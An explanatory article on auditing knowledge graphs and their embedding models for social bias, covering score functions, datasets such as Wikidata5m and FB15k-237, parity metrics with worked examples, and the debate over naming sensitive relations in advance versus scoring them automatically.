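# Choosing sensitive relations and bias metrics when auditing knowledge graphs

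## Knowledge graphs, embeddings and the parts of a bias audit

A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triple, which links two things. Search engines, voice assistants and recommender systems use these graphs, and many of the facts are about people, such as their birthplaces, jobs and marriages. A bias audit checks whether a graph, or a model trained on one, treats groups of people unfairly. Someone has to decide which kinds of fact count as sensitive (gender, nationality, perhaps even a given name) and which metric to use for bias. Researchers disagree about who should decide. Some name the sensitive facts in advance, some have a program score many kinds of fact and then review the highest-scoring ones, and some want experts to judge each application separately.

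### Triples and missing links

A triple stores one fact as a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. An entity is a person, place, thing or idea, and a relation is a kind of link between two entities. *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (Keidar, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a knowledge graph as a set of triples (h, r, t) from E × R × E, where E is the set of entities and R is the set of relations. Seven triples are enough to make a small graph of people.

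| Head | Relation | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | gender | female |
| Marie Curie | occupation | physicist |
| Marie Curie | place of birth | Warsaw |
| Marie Curie | spouse | Pierre Curie |
| Pierre Curie | gender | male |
| Pierre Curie | occupation | physicist |
| Warsaw | country | Poland |

Warsaw is the tail of one triple and the head of another, so a program can follow the links from Marie Curie to Warsaw to Poland. The graph is also incomplete, with no nationality for Marie Curie and no birthplace for Pierre. A missing triple means only that nobody has entered the fact, not that the fact is false.

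Real graphs have the same problem on a large scale. Toutanova and Chen (2015), in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, call the coverage of the big collaborative graphs "far from complete". Link prediction fills in the missing part of a triple by ranking candidate entities. In their example, the graph lacks Barack Obama's nationality but records that he was born in Honolulu and that Honolulu is a city in the United States. From those two triples, a program can rank the United States first.

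Such inferences can be wrong. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016) point out in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* that a man born in Athens need not be Greek. Similarly, Marie Curie was born in Warsaw but became a French citizen. A program that predicts a missing fact about one person has to rely on patterns among other people, and some of those patterns follow gender, religion or nationality. Auditors therefore examine link prediction as well as the stored facts.

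### How an embedding model scores a triple

Most link predictors that auditors have examined are embedding models. These models represent each entity and each relation as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A score function takes the embeddings of a triple's two entities and its relation and returns one number for how plausible the triple is.

The simplest score function in common use comes from TransE, a model that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. TransE treats a relation as a shift. Add the relation's numbers to the head's numbers, and the result should land near the tail. The score is the distance by which it misses, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

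score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

Suppose each list has only two numbers, although Bordes and colleagues used 50 for their Freebase test set and later audits use several hundred. Let Marie Curie be (0, 1) and occupation be (0.8, −0.5). The model adds them to get (0.8, 0.5) and compares that point with every candidate.

| Candidate | Embedding | Distance from Marie Curie herself | Score for (Marie Curie, occupation, candidate) |
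|---|---|---|---|
| physicist | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| dancer | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.63 | −0.36 |
| lawyer | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.90 | −1.32 |

The model ranks physicist above dancer as Marie Curie's profession, although dancer lies closer to her on the plane, because it adds the relation before measuring distance. Bias tests for word embeddings had relied on the plain distance between two words, which can pick out the wrong profession in a graph embedding. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) emphasise this problem in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*. Their measure moves a person's embedding slightly towards one group and records how the scores change.

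The program learns the numbers through training, starting with random lists. It takes a true triple and replaces the head or tail with a random entity to make a corrupted triple, which it presumes is false. It then adjusts the lists whenever the true triple fails to beat the corrupted one by a fixed margin. With a margin of 1, the penalty for dancer in the example is 1 + 0.10 − 0.36 = 0.74, so training would push dancer further away. For lawyer the same sum is below zero, so there is no penalty. Training can use any regularity that helps true triples beat corrupted ones, so if gender helps to separate physicists from dancers in the data, nothing in the procedure prevents the lists from encoding it.

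Three other models recur in the audits:

- DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies the three lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so swapping head and tail leaves the score unchanged.
- ComplEx, from Trouillon and colleagues, does the same with complex numbers and flips the sign of the tail's imaginary part, which makes the order of head and tail matter.
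- RotatE, from Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, also uses complex numbers, but each relation rotates the head's numbers by fixed angles, and the score is again the distance by which the result misses the tail.

These differences affect how the models represent facts about people. DistMult handles relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage, well, but it cannot represent the direction of a one-way relation such as occupation. TransE has the opposite problem because, as Sun and colleagues explain, it can represent a two-way relation only as a shift of zero, which pulls spouses towards the same point.

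### The graphs that auditors use

Wikidata is a free graph that volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. It opened in 2012 and held about 1.65 billion statements by early 2025. Freebase, the other usual source, had around 1.2 billion triples and more than 80 million entities when Bordes and colleagues used it in 2013. Researchers usually train on extracts of these graphs, and the way an extract is selected determines which people it includes.

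Bordes and colleagues built a dataset from Freebase by keeping entities that had at least 100 mentions and also appeared in a separate database of links to Wikipedia, which left 14,951 entities. Toutanova and Chen then noticed that the training data already directly linked the two entities in 81% of the test triples, often through the same relation in reverse. They removed the near-duplicate and inverse relations to create FB15k-237, which has 237 relations, 14,541 entities and about 310,000 triples.

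Wikidata5m is far larger, with 4.6 million entities, 822 relations and 20.6 million triples. A third of the entities are people. Wang and colleagues (2019) built it from a July 2019 copy of Wikidata for *KEPLER*, a language model that also learns from a graph. They discarded every entity that had no Wikipedia page or a description shorter than five words, so any audit on this set leaves out people without a Wikipedia page. That filter is unlikely to be neutral. In their survey *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, Kraft and Usbeck (2022) cite findings that women face a higher barrier to getting a biographical entry, and that about 70% of the people in Wikidata are male and 20% female, with no gender given for roughly 10%.

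Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023) found in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* that Wikidata5m does not contain the gender relation, although gender is the attribute that bias researchers study most. They had to merge in gender facts from a 2022 copy of Wikidata, and then sampled the result down to 3.1 million triples about people.

### Six choices in every audit

An auditor of any knowledge graph has to choose six things. The first is the sensitive relation, whose values divide people into groups that the auditor thinks should receive equal treatment. The second is which of those groups to compare, since a relation such as nationality has dozens of values. The third is the target relation, whose predictions the auditor checks, and it is nearly always occupation. The other three are the model, the metric, and the threshold above which a score is cause for concern.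 In two of the audits already mentioned, the auditors made these choices as follows.

| Choice | Keidar and colleagues | Schwertmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive relation | Many, including gender, nationality, languages, given name and place of birth | Gender |
| Groups | Each value of the relation in turn, then an average | Men and women |
| Target relation | Occupation: the 5 or 10 most common, the rest merged as "other" | Occupation: 8 common ones, the rest merged as "other" |
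| Model | TransE, DistMult, ComplEx, RotatE | TransE, DistMult, RotatE, and a model that also reads text descriptions |
| Metric | Two parity distances and translational likelihood (the nudging measure) | Gaps in selection rate, precision and recall |
| Threshold | None | None |

Some of these decisions were due to scarce data. Schwertmann and colleagues compared only men and women because all other gender identities together came to fewer than 500 facts. They also merged some occupations into "other", which is the largest class in their test data, so a bias against women in a rare profession would not show up.

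The missing threshold in the last row matters more. Keidar and colleagues leave it to future work and warn that a carelessly chosen one could introduce its own biases. Without a threshold, "biased" can only mean "scores higher than the other relations" or "scores higher than the other models", and a reader of either audit has to decide how much bias is too much. Fisher and colleagues leave open the related question of which professions may legitimately vary with gender or religion. Nun and baritone may vary, for example, but banker perhaps should not. They say the answer depends on the user and the application, and they offer no list.

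### Four rates and the conditions built on them

The parity metrics come from research on classifiers, which assign each case to one of several classes, so auditors first have to turn link prediction into classification. Schwertmann and colleagues take the top-ranked tail as the model's answer. Keidar and colleagues instead train a separate classifier to predict a person's occupation from their embedding. The first method has the known flaw that it can count correct answers as errors when a person has several occupations. Marie Curie was a physicist and a chemist, but if the test data contain only the physicist triple, the answer "chemist" is marked wrong.

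Suppose a model has predicted occupations for 100 men and 100 women, and the auditor looks at one class, lawyer.

| | Predicted lawyer, is one | Predicted lawyer, is not | Not predicted, is one | Not predicted, is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16 | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| Women | 4 | 1 | 6 | 89 |

Four rates follow from these counts, and each has a parity condition, which holds when the rate is the same in both groups.

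| Rate | What it divides | Men | Women | Condition if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Predicted lawyers by everyone in the group | 20/100 = 20% | 5/100 = 5% | Demographic parity |
| Precision | Correct predictions by all predicted lawyers | 16/20 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% | Predictive parity |
| Recall | Correct predictions by all actual lawyers | 16/20 = 80% | 4/10 = 40% | Equality of opportunity |
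| False positive rate | Wrong predictions by all who are not lawyers | 4/80 = 5% | 1/90 = 1.1% | Equal false positive rates |

This model satisfies predictive parity exactly, because its predictions that someone is a lawyer are correct four times in five for both women and men. However, it misses six of the ten female lawyers and only four of the twenty male lawyers. The conditions can therefore conflict, and the audit's result depends on which one the auditor chose.

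Let ŷ be the predicted occupation, y the recorded one and s the group. The selection rate for occupation a is P(ŷ = a | s), precision is P(y = a | ŷ = a, s), recall is P(ŷ = a | y = a, s), and the false positive rate is P(ŷ = a | y ≠ a, s). The gap in each metric is the absolute difference between the groups. An audit computes the gap for every occupation and then combines the results. Keidar and colleagues add the gaps, while Schwertmann and colleagues take the mean. Neither audit reports false positive rates.

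The notation is useful because the verbal descriptions in both papers don't match the numbers. Keidar and colleagues describe their predictive parity distance as a comparison of precision, but their formula conditions on the recorded occupation, y = a, so it compares recall. If their code follows the formula, their predictive parity scores measure equality of opportunity.

Schwertmann and colleagues make a slip in reporting the selection rate. They define it with the formula above, but their figures for men and women add up to 1 for every model (0.76 and 0.24 for TransE, for example). The figures must therefore be shares, meaning the proportions of men and women among all the people whom the model calls lawyers. In the table of counts, those shares would be 80% and 20%, while the selection rates are 20% and 5%. The difference is serious when the groups are unequal in size. Their test data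 have 871 facts about men and 149 about women, so a model that ignored gender entirely would satisfy demographic parity and still show a gap of about 0.71 in shares. The gaps they report, which run from 0.32 to 0.57, therefore do not measure distance from demographic parity.

### A skewed record, a skewed model and an unfair use

Papers on this subject use the word "bias" for at least three different things, so readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

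The record can be skewed. In the test data of Schwertmann and colleagues, 85% of the occupation facts concern men, including all 26 facts about screenwriters. Part of such a skew comes from the world, where some professions long shut women out, and part from the judgments of the people who write the record about who is notable. Kraft and Usbeck cite a count in which researcher is the most common occupation in Wikidata, although only about 2% of people in the United States are researchers. An auditor cannot separate the two causes using the graph's counts alone.

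The model can be skewed in what it predicts or in how often it is right. This skew usually comes from the record, but the model does not always reproduce it exactly. The most accurate model that Schwertmann and colleagues tested uses a short text about each person as input. A fifth of the people it labelled screenwriters were women, although the test data had no women screenwriters. An auditor could not have predicted that figure from a count of the record.

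Whether a bias is unfair also depends on the application. Keidar and colleagues would remove gender bias from a system that answers questions about historical figures, but would keep gender in medical data, where it can help with diagnosis. Fisher and colleagues imagine a fact-checker that uses embeddings to vet new triples before they are added to a graph. It would be less likely to accept that a woman is a politician than that a man is. The same embedding might do little harm in a film recommender. An auditor therefore cannot detect this kind of unfairness with a score computed from the graph alone.

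Kraft and Usbeck give an example that distinguishes the three. A graph in which every president of the United States is male is factual in that it represents the world as it is and has been. A model that learns from this graph will tend to predict that people of other genders cannot or will not become president, which is legally false. They conclude that a basis for inference should describe the world as it should be.

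That seems right for some inferences and wrong for others. The male pattern is good evidence for filling a gap in the record of nineteenth-century presidents, but using it to rate the prospects of people alive today carries an old exclusion forward. No one can repair the graph itself, because adding a woman to the list of past presidents would make it false, so the correction has to go into the model or the rules for its use. Even there, the correction is contestable. Keidar and colleagues repeat a warning from Janowicz and colleagues (2018) that debiasing rests on social norms and risks turning into censorship.

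The parity conditions differ in the same way. Precision and recall are calculated on the assumption that the record is true. A model that predicted the presidency for exactly the men who held it would score 100% on both, and neither rate would be defined for women, because there would be no women presidents in the record or the predictions. Demographic parity compares selection rates, which depend only on the predictions, so it would show a gap. Keidar and colleagues note that if every photographer in a graph were Christian, an accurate classifier would score badly on demographic parity and a random one would score well. An auditor choosing between recall and the selection rate is therefore deciding whether to accept the record as the standard.

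## The case for naming sensitive relations in advance

Most auditors choose a sensitive relation, such as gender or religion, before they compute anything, and then measure how a model's predictions differ between the groups. One argument for this order is that sensitivity is a moral and legal status, which auditors can't determine from statistics. Another is that listing the relations beforehand stops auditors from searching the results for something to report.

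Schwertmann and colleagues define a sensitive attribute as an inherent characteristic "worthy of (legal or other) protection". A graph doesn't record which characteristics deserve protection. Their dataset of 3.1 million triples about people has 4,956 triples for field of work and 123 for sexual orientation. Someone who works in botany is probably a botanist, so a model's predictions for people in botany and people in law will differ enormously without wronging anyone. The triples for sexual orientation are too few for a reliable score on anything. A ranking by size of effect would probably put field of work near the top and might leave out sexual orientation altogether. People know that sexual orientation matters more because they know how employers and states have treated gay people.

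Naming relations in advance also reduces false alarms. The same dataset has 225 relations. Suppose that none of them affected the predictions, and that an auditor flagged every relation whose gap would arise by chance only one time in twenty. The auditor would still flag about eleven, and a report on those eleven would appear to show bias. An auditor who had named a single relation would have a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm. Choosing relations after seeing the results can also hide problems, since a company that audits its own product could test many relations and publish only the small gaps. The auditor has to name the groups in advance too, because a relation with 100 values, as nationality easily has, offers 4,950 pairs of groups to compare.

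### The lists in European law

An auditor in Europe can use the list of protected grounds in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The article prohibits discrimination on more than a dozen grounds, including sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, as well as less familiar ones like property and birth. The list is open, since the article introduces it with "such as". Its second paragraph also prohibits discrimination based on nationality within the scope of the EU treaties.

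Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a shorter, closed list with a different purpose. It restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. The table shows both lists alongside relations in Wikidata and gives the number of triples Schwertmann and colleagues had for each relation.

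| Trait | Charter, Article 21 | GDPR, Article 9 | Wikidata relation | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | Yes (sex) | No | sex or gender | 418,622 |
| Nationality | Yes, within the scope of the treaties | No | country of citizenship | 319,123 |
| Political opinion | Yes | Yes | member of political party | 35,233 |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | religion | 7,827 |
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | ethnic group | 7,751 |
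| Language | Yes | No | native language | 5,495 |
| Disability or health | Disability | Health | medical condition | 1,049 |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | sexual orientation | 123 |

The two lists disagree about gender. An auditor who took Article 9 as the list of sensitive relations would skip it.

Someone also has to translate legal terms into relations, and those choices are open to dispute. Schwertmann and colleagues class party membership as a possible target relation to predict, although both legal texts cover political opinion. People choose their party, which may be why they classed it this way, but people also choose and leave religions. They treat native language as a sign of nationality, whereas the Charter lists language as a separate ground. None of the relations they selected expresses age, although they give age as an example of a sensitive attribute.

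The GDPR also creates a practical obstacle. To test whether a system treats Muslims and Christians alike, an auditor has to know who belongs to which group, and Article 9 restricts the use of that information. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, contains an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring tools. They may process special categories of data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, provided they have safeguards and cannot do so effectively with other data, such as synthetic data.

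This new rule replaced Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2025) analysed in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* as part of a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extended the legal basis for some bias-detection work and moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary.

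The exception takes its categories from the GDPR, so it does not help auditors choose which traits to audit, but it seems to favour auditors who name relations in advance. A provider who suspects that a hiring tool disadvantages Muslims can explain why it needs data on religion, while one who wants to score every relation to see what turns up would probably find it harder to show that the data is "strictly necessary". Much of Wikidata can be audited without the exception, since the GDPR does not cover people who have died.

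### How translational likelihood works

Fisher and colleagues designed translational likelihood for an auditor who has already named a relation and two opposed values, such as gender, with the values male and female. They first considered simpler measures based on distance. The standard bias test for word embeddings, for example, compares how far a word is from two sets of words, such as male and female terms. These distances leave out the relation, as the Marie Curie example showed. Fisher and colleagues expect them to be even less informative with ComplEx and RotatE, which transform the head entity in more complicated ways.

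They also tried comparing a man with a woman. For each occupation in Wikidata, they subtracted Michelle Obama's score from Barack Obama's. Zoologist was the most "male" occupation (8.10), ahead of president of the United States (7.71), and ballet dancer and supervillain were also in the top twenty. Lawyer was the most "female" (8.66), although the data had 55,205 male lawyers and 5,691 female ones. Military commander was also on the female list, although the data had 1,077 male commanders and no female ones. When they did the same with Donald and Melania Trump, the lists overlapped very little with the Obamas' lists. The differences depended mostly on which triples each person happened to appear in.

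Averaging over many such pairs would reduce the noise but leave another problem. More men than women in Wikidata were military commanders, so the men's average score for that occupation would be higher even if the model had learned nothing except people's actual jobs. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would change its estimate purely because of gender. Their measure therefore holds the person constant and shifts only how male or female the model takes that person to be:

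1. Take a person's trained embedding and compute m = score(person, gender, male) − score(person, gender, female).
2. Move the embedding one small step in the direction that raises m fastest, which is one step of gradient ascent: person′ = person + α × ∂m/∂person. They set α, the step size, to 0.01.
3. Rescore each occupation p and record the change, score(person′, occupation, p) − score(person, occupation, p).
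4. Average the change over all the people in the graph. The result is the bias score of occupation p, and a positive number means that the occupation leans male.

The model needs no retraining, so an auditor can apply the measure to embeddings that someone else has built.

We can work through one step with the toy embeddings from the previous section. Fisher and colleagues use a version of TransE that scores a triple by a dot product, (h + r) · t, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Let male be (0.6, 0) and female be (0, 0.8). Then m = (person + gender) · (male − female), and m rises fastest when person moves in the direction male − female, which is (0.6, −0.8). One step in that direction moves Marie Curie's embedding from (0, 1) to (0.006, 0.992).

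| Occupation | Embedding | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.0800 | 0.0900 | +0.0100 |
| physicist | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.9400 | 0.9400 | 0 |
| dancer | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8800 | 0.8772 | −0.0028 |

In this model, lawyer leans male, dancer leans female and physicist is neutral. The model still ranks physicist first and lawyer last for Marie Curie. These results are compatible because the measure is based on how scores change, regardless of which occupation scores highest.

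The change for occupation p is α × (male − female) · p, which doesn't depend on Marie Curie's embedding. Pierre Curie, or anyone else in the graph, would give the same three changes, so the averaging in step 4 adds nothing. The same is true of ComplEx, the other model that Fisher and colleagues tested, because its score is also linear in the head's embedding. The person would matter under the original TransE, which uses distance.

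The embedding of the occupation relation also drops out of the formula. For this version of TransE, translational likelihood compares an occupation directly with male and female, much like the word-embedding test that Fisher and colleagues rejected because it ignored the relation. Their numbers still correctly describe how this model's scores respond to a nudge, but the advantage they claim over direct comparison appears only with score functions that keep the relation, such as ComplEx's.

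### Bankers, nurses and baritones

Fisher and colleagues trained TransE on Wikidata, using 200 numbers to represent each entity, and ranked the occupations with at least 20 people. These are some of the highest scores in each direction.

| Occupation | Leans | Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baritone | male | 0.132 | 44 | 0 |
| banker | male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
| priest | male | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 |
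| nun | female | 0.174 | 8 | 1,754 |
| activist | female | 0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 |
| nurse | female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |

The scores have no natural unit. Doubling α would double all of them, so 0.121 means only that banker leans male more than most occupations do in this model.

The scores follow the counts in the graph closely but not perfectly. Women make up 4% of the bankers and about 1% of the priests, yet banker has the higher score. Activist scores slightly above nurse, although women make up 61% of the activists and 90% of the nurses. Fisher and colleagues say that the graph's interconnected structure makes such differences hard to diagnose.

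They also compared religions, nationalities and ethnic groups. Economist and entrepreneur leaned Jewish when they compared Jewish with African American, and terrorist, which Wikidata stores as an occupation, leaned Muslim when they compared Islam with Catholicism. These results are good evidence for starting from a list, because the stereotypes are old and notorious and the researchers found them by knowing which groups to compare.

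One of their examples of a bias that a simple count would miss is weaker than it looks, because comparing rates would have caught it. Publisher leaned Jewish, although the graph had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. According to their footnote, Wikidata had 1,588 people with Jewish ethnicity and 16,280 African Americans, so about 1% of the Jewish group were publishers, against 0.1% of the African American group. Restaurateur is a better example, because it also leaned Jewish even though the Jewish group had the lower rate. However, there was only one Jewish restaurateur, against 21 African American ones, so that case depends on a single person.

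The meaning of such a result depends on which values the auditor compares. "Leans Jewish" is short for "leans Jewish rather than African American", and Fisher and colleagues give no reason for pairing those two groups. An auditor can instead compare one nationality with the average of all the others by changing the formula for m. Fisher and colleagues point out that the result would then depend heavily on which other nationalities the auditor included and how much weight those with few people and noisy embeddings received.

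The ranking also puts baritone next to banker, and Fisher and colleagues let each user decide which of the two may properly vary with gender. That weakens the argument that naming sensitive relations in advance prevents auditors from picking findings afterwards. They named gender in advance, but anyone reading the top twenty can still choose to count banker as a finding but not baritone. An auditor could avoid this by also listing in advance the occupations that ought to be neutral. Some would be hard to classify. The Catholic Church ordains only men as priests, while many Anglican churches ordain women, and Wikidata's "priest" may cover both.

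### Projection onto a gender direction

The projection measure, which Bourli and Pitoura published in 2020, also starts from a named relation and two values. Bourli (2021) describes it in the thesis *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. For gender, the auditor subtracts the embedding of male from that of female to get a gender direction, and measures how much of an occupation's embedding lies along it. A long projection means a strong association with gender, and a separate comparison with the two values shows whether the occupation leans male or female.

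Bourli presents the projection as simpler than translational likelihood and much faster, because it doesn't involve the millions of people in the graph. Apart from sign and scale, the projection equals α × (male − female) · p, so on Fisher and colleagues' version of TransE the two measures would rank the occupations identically. Bourli used the distance version, where the rankings can differ.

On an extract of Wikidata with 16.4 million triples, bishop had the largest male projection under TransE (0.31) and softball player the largest female one (0.53). Neither was among the five most skewed occupations in the data, which Bourli measured by comparing the share of all men who have an occupation with the share of all women. By that measure, association football player and politician were the most skewed toward men, and actor and singer toward women. Bourli attributes the mismatch to TransE,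 which represents relations poorly when one person can have several occupations and many people can share one occupation.

Fisher and colleagues tested religion and ethnicity on extracts of Freebase, as did Bourli, but they chose different values to compare. Bourli compared Catholicism with Judaism, and African American with German. In the second comparison, rabbi ranked among the five most German occupations. So two teams that agree on which relations are sensitive can still publish results that can't be compared.

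### What researchers actually pick

The literature covers very little of the Charter's list, which suggests that moral and legal status have not guided the choice of relations. Kraft and Usbeck found 18 peer-reviewed papers since 2010 on social bias in knowledge graphs, covering stages from writing triples to using embeddings. All the studies with bias metrics examined gender and treated it as binary. A few added ethnicity, religion or nationality. Occupation was by far the most common attribute compared with these. Only Keidar and colleagues proposed combining results across a whole set of sensitive relations. Kraft and Usbeck also doubt that the metrics capture gender bias as social scientists understand it.

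Schwertmann and colleagues are unusually open about why they chose gender, saying that the choice is "largely subject to" how common a relation is in the data. They next considered citizenship, and counted 1,042 occupation facts in their test data about people with a known citizenship. Of these, 357 concerned Americans, 80 French people and 74 Britons, and the other 531 were spread over 110 countries. The data included only one French lawyer and one British lawyer, so they reasonably decided that comparing those groups would be uninformative. They also rejected place of education as a target relation because only Harvard, Yale and the University of Michigan appeared more than 100 times.

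The researchers caused part of this scarcity themselves. To save computing time, they kept little more than a quarter of their 11.1 million triples and measured bias only on the 5% of those that they held out for testing. The full set had about 27,000 triples each for religion and ethnic group, three and a half times as many as they kept. They put more effort into gender, adding 1.5 million facts that Wikidata5m lacked. This was a decision about what mattered, and it partly explains why their audit had so much gender data.

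A larger sample would not have let the audit score every group. The full set held fewer than 500 facts about non-binary people and others outside the categories of male and female. Schwertmann and colleagues put this group at 0.005% of the gender facts, against estimates of 0.1% to 2% for the population. The graph therefore under-represents these people by a factor of at least 20, a serious bias that is also why the audit has no score for them. Ethnicity has a related problem. Kraft and Usbeck cite a count in which editors recorded Greek most often for historical figures and African American most often for modern ones, which suggests that editors note ethnicity for some groups and omit it for others.

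An auditor can keep the benefits of a list despite such gaps by reporting on every item. If Schwertmann and colleagues had started from the Charter, their results would have shown a score for sex and "too few data" for most other grounds. Readers would then know that nobody had tested for bias by disability or sexual orientation, and wouldn't take a missing score as evidence that there was none. Their appendix on rejected attributes comes close to this, but few audits include such an appendix.

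In a later benchmark, the choice of sensitive attribute depended on what the data contained. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, tested methods for reducing bias in graph neural networks, which are models that classify an entity partly from its neighbours. Sasaki built datasets of people from Wikidata and two other large public graphs, YAGO and DBpedia. The sensitive attribute is gender in Wikidata and nationality, coded as Western or non-Western, in the other two. Sasaki explains that YAGO and DBpedia contain no gender information, and that gender and nationality are both of concern in society.

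The first reason is less decisive than it sounds. Schwertmann and colleagues filled the same gap in Wikidata5m from another source, and Kraft and Usbeck describe a 2021 study by Radstok and colleagues that balanced a DBpedia extract by gender. The first reason also doesn't explain why gender is the benchmark's only sensitive attribute for Wikidata, which records citizenship for many people.

The switch makes the three graphs hard to compare. The shares below are calculated from Sasaki's counts of people in each group and class. The task in YAGO and DBpedia is to distinguish people in politics, government, education and academia from people in arts and entertainment, while in Wikidata it is to distinguish politicians from everyone else.

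| Graph | Groups | Share in the political class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | Western / non-Western | 49% / 47% | 2 points |
| DBpedia | Western / non-Western | 67% / 55% | 13 points |
| Wikidata | men / women | 77% / 21% | 56 points |

The table can't show whether Wikidata is far more skewed than YAGO, because the rows differ in the sensitive attribute and the definition of the class as well as in the graph, and any of these could have produced the larger gap. The gaps would have been comparable if Sasaki had fixed nationality as the sensitive attribute, and one definition of the class, for all three graphs.

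## The case for scoring relations automatically

An auditor who works from a list can find only the biases that the list covers. This is Keidar and colleagues' main criticism of earlier work, in which researchers picked by hand the relations to debias, meaning those whose influence they would remove from the embeddings. Researchers who choose this way follow their own preconceptions, so "some potential biases may go unnoticed while others are exaggerated". Keidar and colleagues prefer to compute a bias score for many relations and let people decide after seeing the scores.

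They give ZIP codes and given names as examples of relations that people overlook. Both are proxy relations, which aren't sensitive themselves but reveal something that is. A browsing history or the name on a CV can reveal gender, for instance. This is why *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls it ineffective to simply remove gender from a model's input.

An auditor who has already chosen gender as a sensitive relation may not need to add given name, because any effect a name has by revealing gender should show up in a comparison of men and women. Proxies such as given name matter more when the graph lacks the sensitive fact. *BOLD* (Dmitriev, Chekol and Schaefer, 2024) reports that more than 97% of the people in Wikidata have no recorded religion. Given name, by contrast, is one of the most common relations in Wikidata5m.

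Keidar and colleagues didn't score ZIP codes, and the ZIP code study they cite is about a different problem, mismatches with census areas. A Dutch scandal supports their argument better. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays student grants decided which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents using a simple points rule based on type of education, age and distance to the parents' address, which it calculated from postcodes. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that the rule contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. Nobody noticed for over ten years, while the agency scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

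Any list drawn from the EU Charter would include ethnic origin, but an auditor can do little with the list without the data. The agency had to ask the national statistics office for figures on origin, and received only totals for groups of students.

Keidar and colleagues give two further reasons for computing many scores. If several embeddings of one graph show the same bias, the bias probably comes from the graph, and if only one does, the embedding method is the more likely cause. Auditors can also compare several definitions of bias on the same data.

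### From embeddings to a ranked table

The screen works in seven steps:

1. Train embeddings, or take some that already exist. Keidar and colleagues trained TransE, ComplEx, DistMult and RotatE on FB15k-237, and downloaded trained embeddings for Wikidata5m.
2. Train a classifier to predict a person's profession from their embedding. For FB15k-237 they used a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. It chose among the five most common professions and "other".
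3. Take one relation, such as nationality, and one of its values, such as French. Split the people into those who have that value and everyone else. Keidar and colleagues dropped values that appeared fewer than ten times in the test set.
4. Compare the classifier's predictions for the two groups. The result is the bias score for French.
5. Do the same for every other nationality and average the scores. The result is the bias score for nationality.
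6. Repeat this for the other relations and rank them in a table.
7. Give the table to someone who knows the application, who decides which relations to debias, if any.

The classifier's only input is the list of numbers that represents a person. If its predictions differ between French people and everyone else, the numbers must contain some information that differs between the groups. That information could be nationality itself or just the different jobs the two groups do.

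The scores also depend on how good the classifier is. On FB15k-237 it was right about half the time with each of the four embeddings. Its average recall across the six classes was between 0.33 and 0.36, about twice what random guessing would achieve.

### Computing a score by hand

For one value of a relation, let s = 1 stand for the people who have it and s = 0 for everyone else. As before, ŷ is the predicted profession and y the recorded one. Keidar and colleagues define two parity distances, each of which adds up the gaps over all professions a:

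Demographic parity distance = Σₐ |P(ŷ = a | s = 1) − P(ŷ = a | s = 0)|

Predictive parity distance = Σₐ |P(ŷ = a | y = a, s = 1) − P(ŷ = a | y = a, s = 0)|

The score for a relation with n values t₁, …, tₙ is the plain average of the scores for its values:

bias(relation) = (1/n) × Σᵢ bias(s = tᵢ)

Suppose a graph has 300 people of three nationalities, and the classifier has predicted a profession for each.

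| | Actor | Writer | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Polish | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| American | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

The classifier labels 60% of the Americans as actors, 10% as writers and 30% as other. Among the 200 French and Polish people together, the figures are 15%, 55% and 30%. The demographic parity distance for American is therefore 0.45 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.30 for French and 0.60 for Polish, so the score for nationality is (0.90 + 0.30 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.60.

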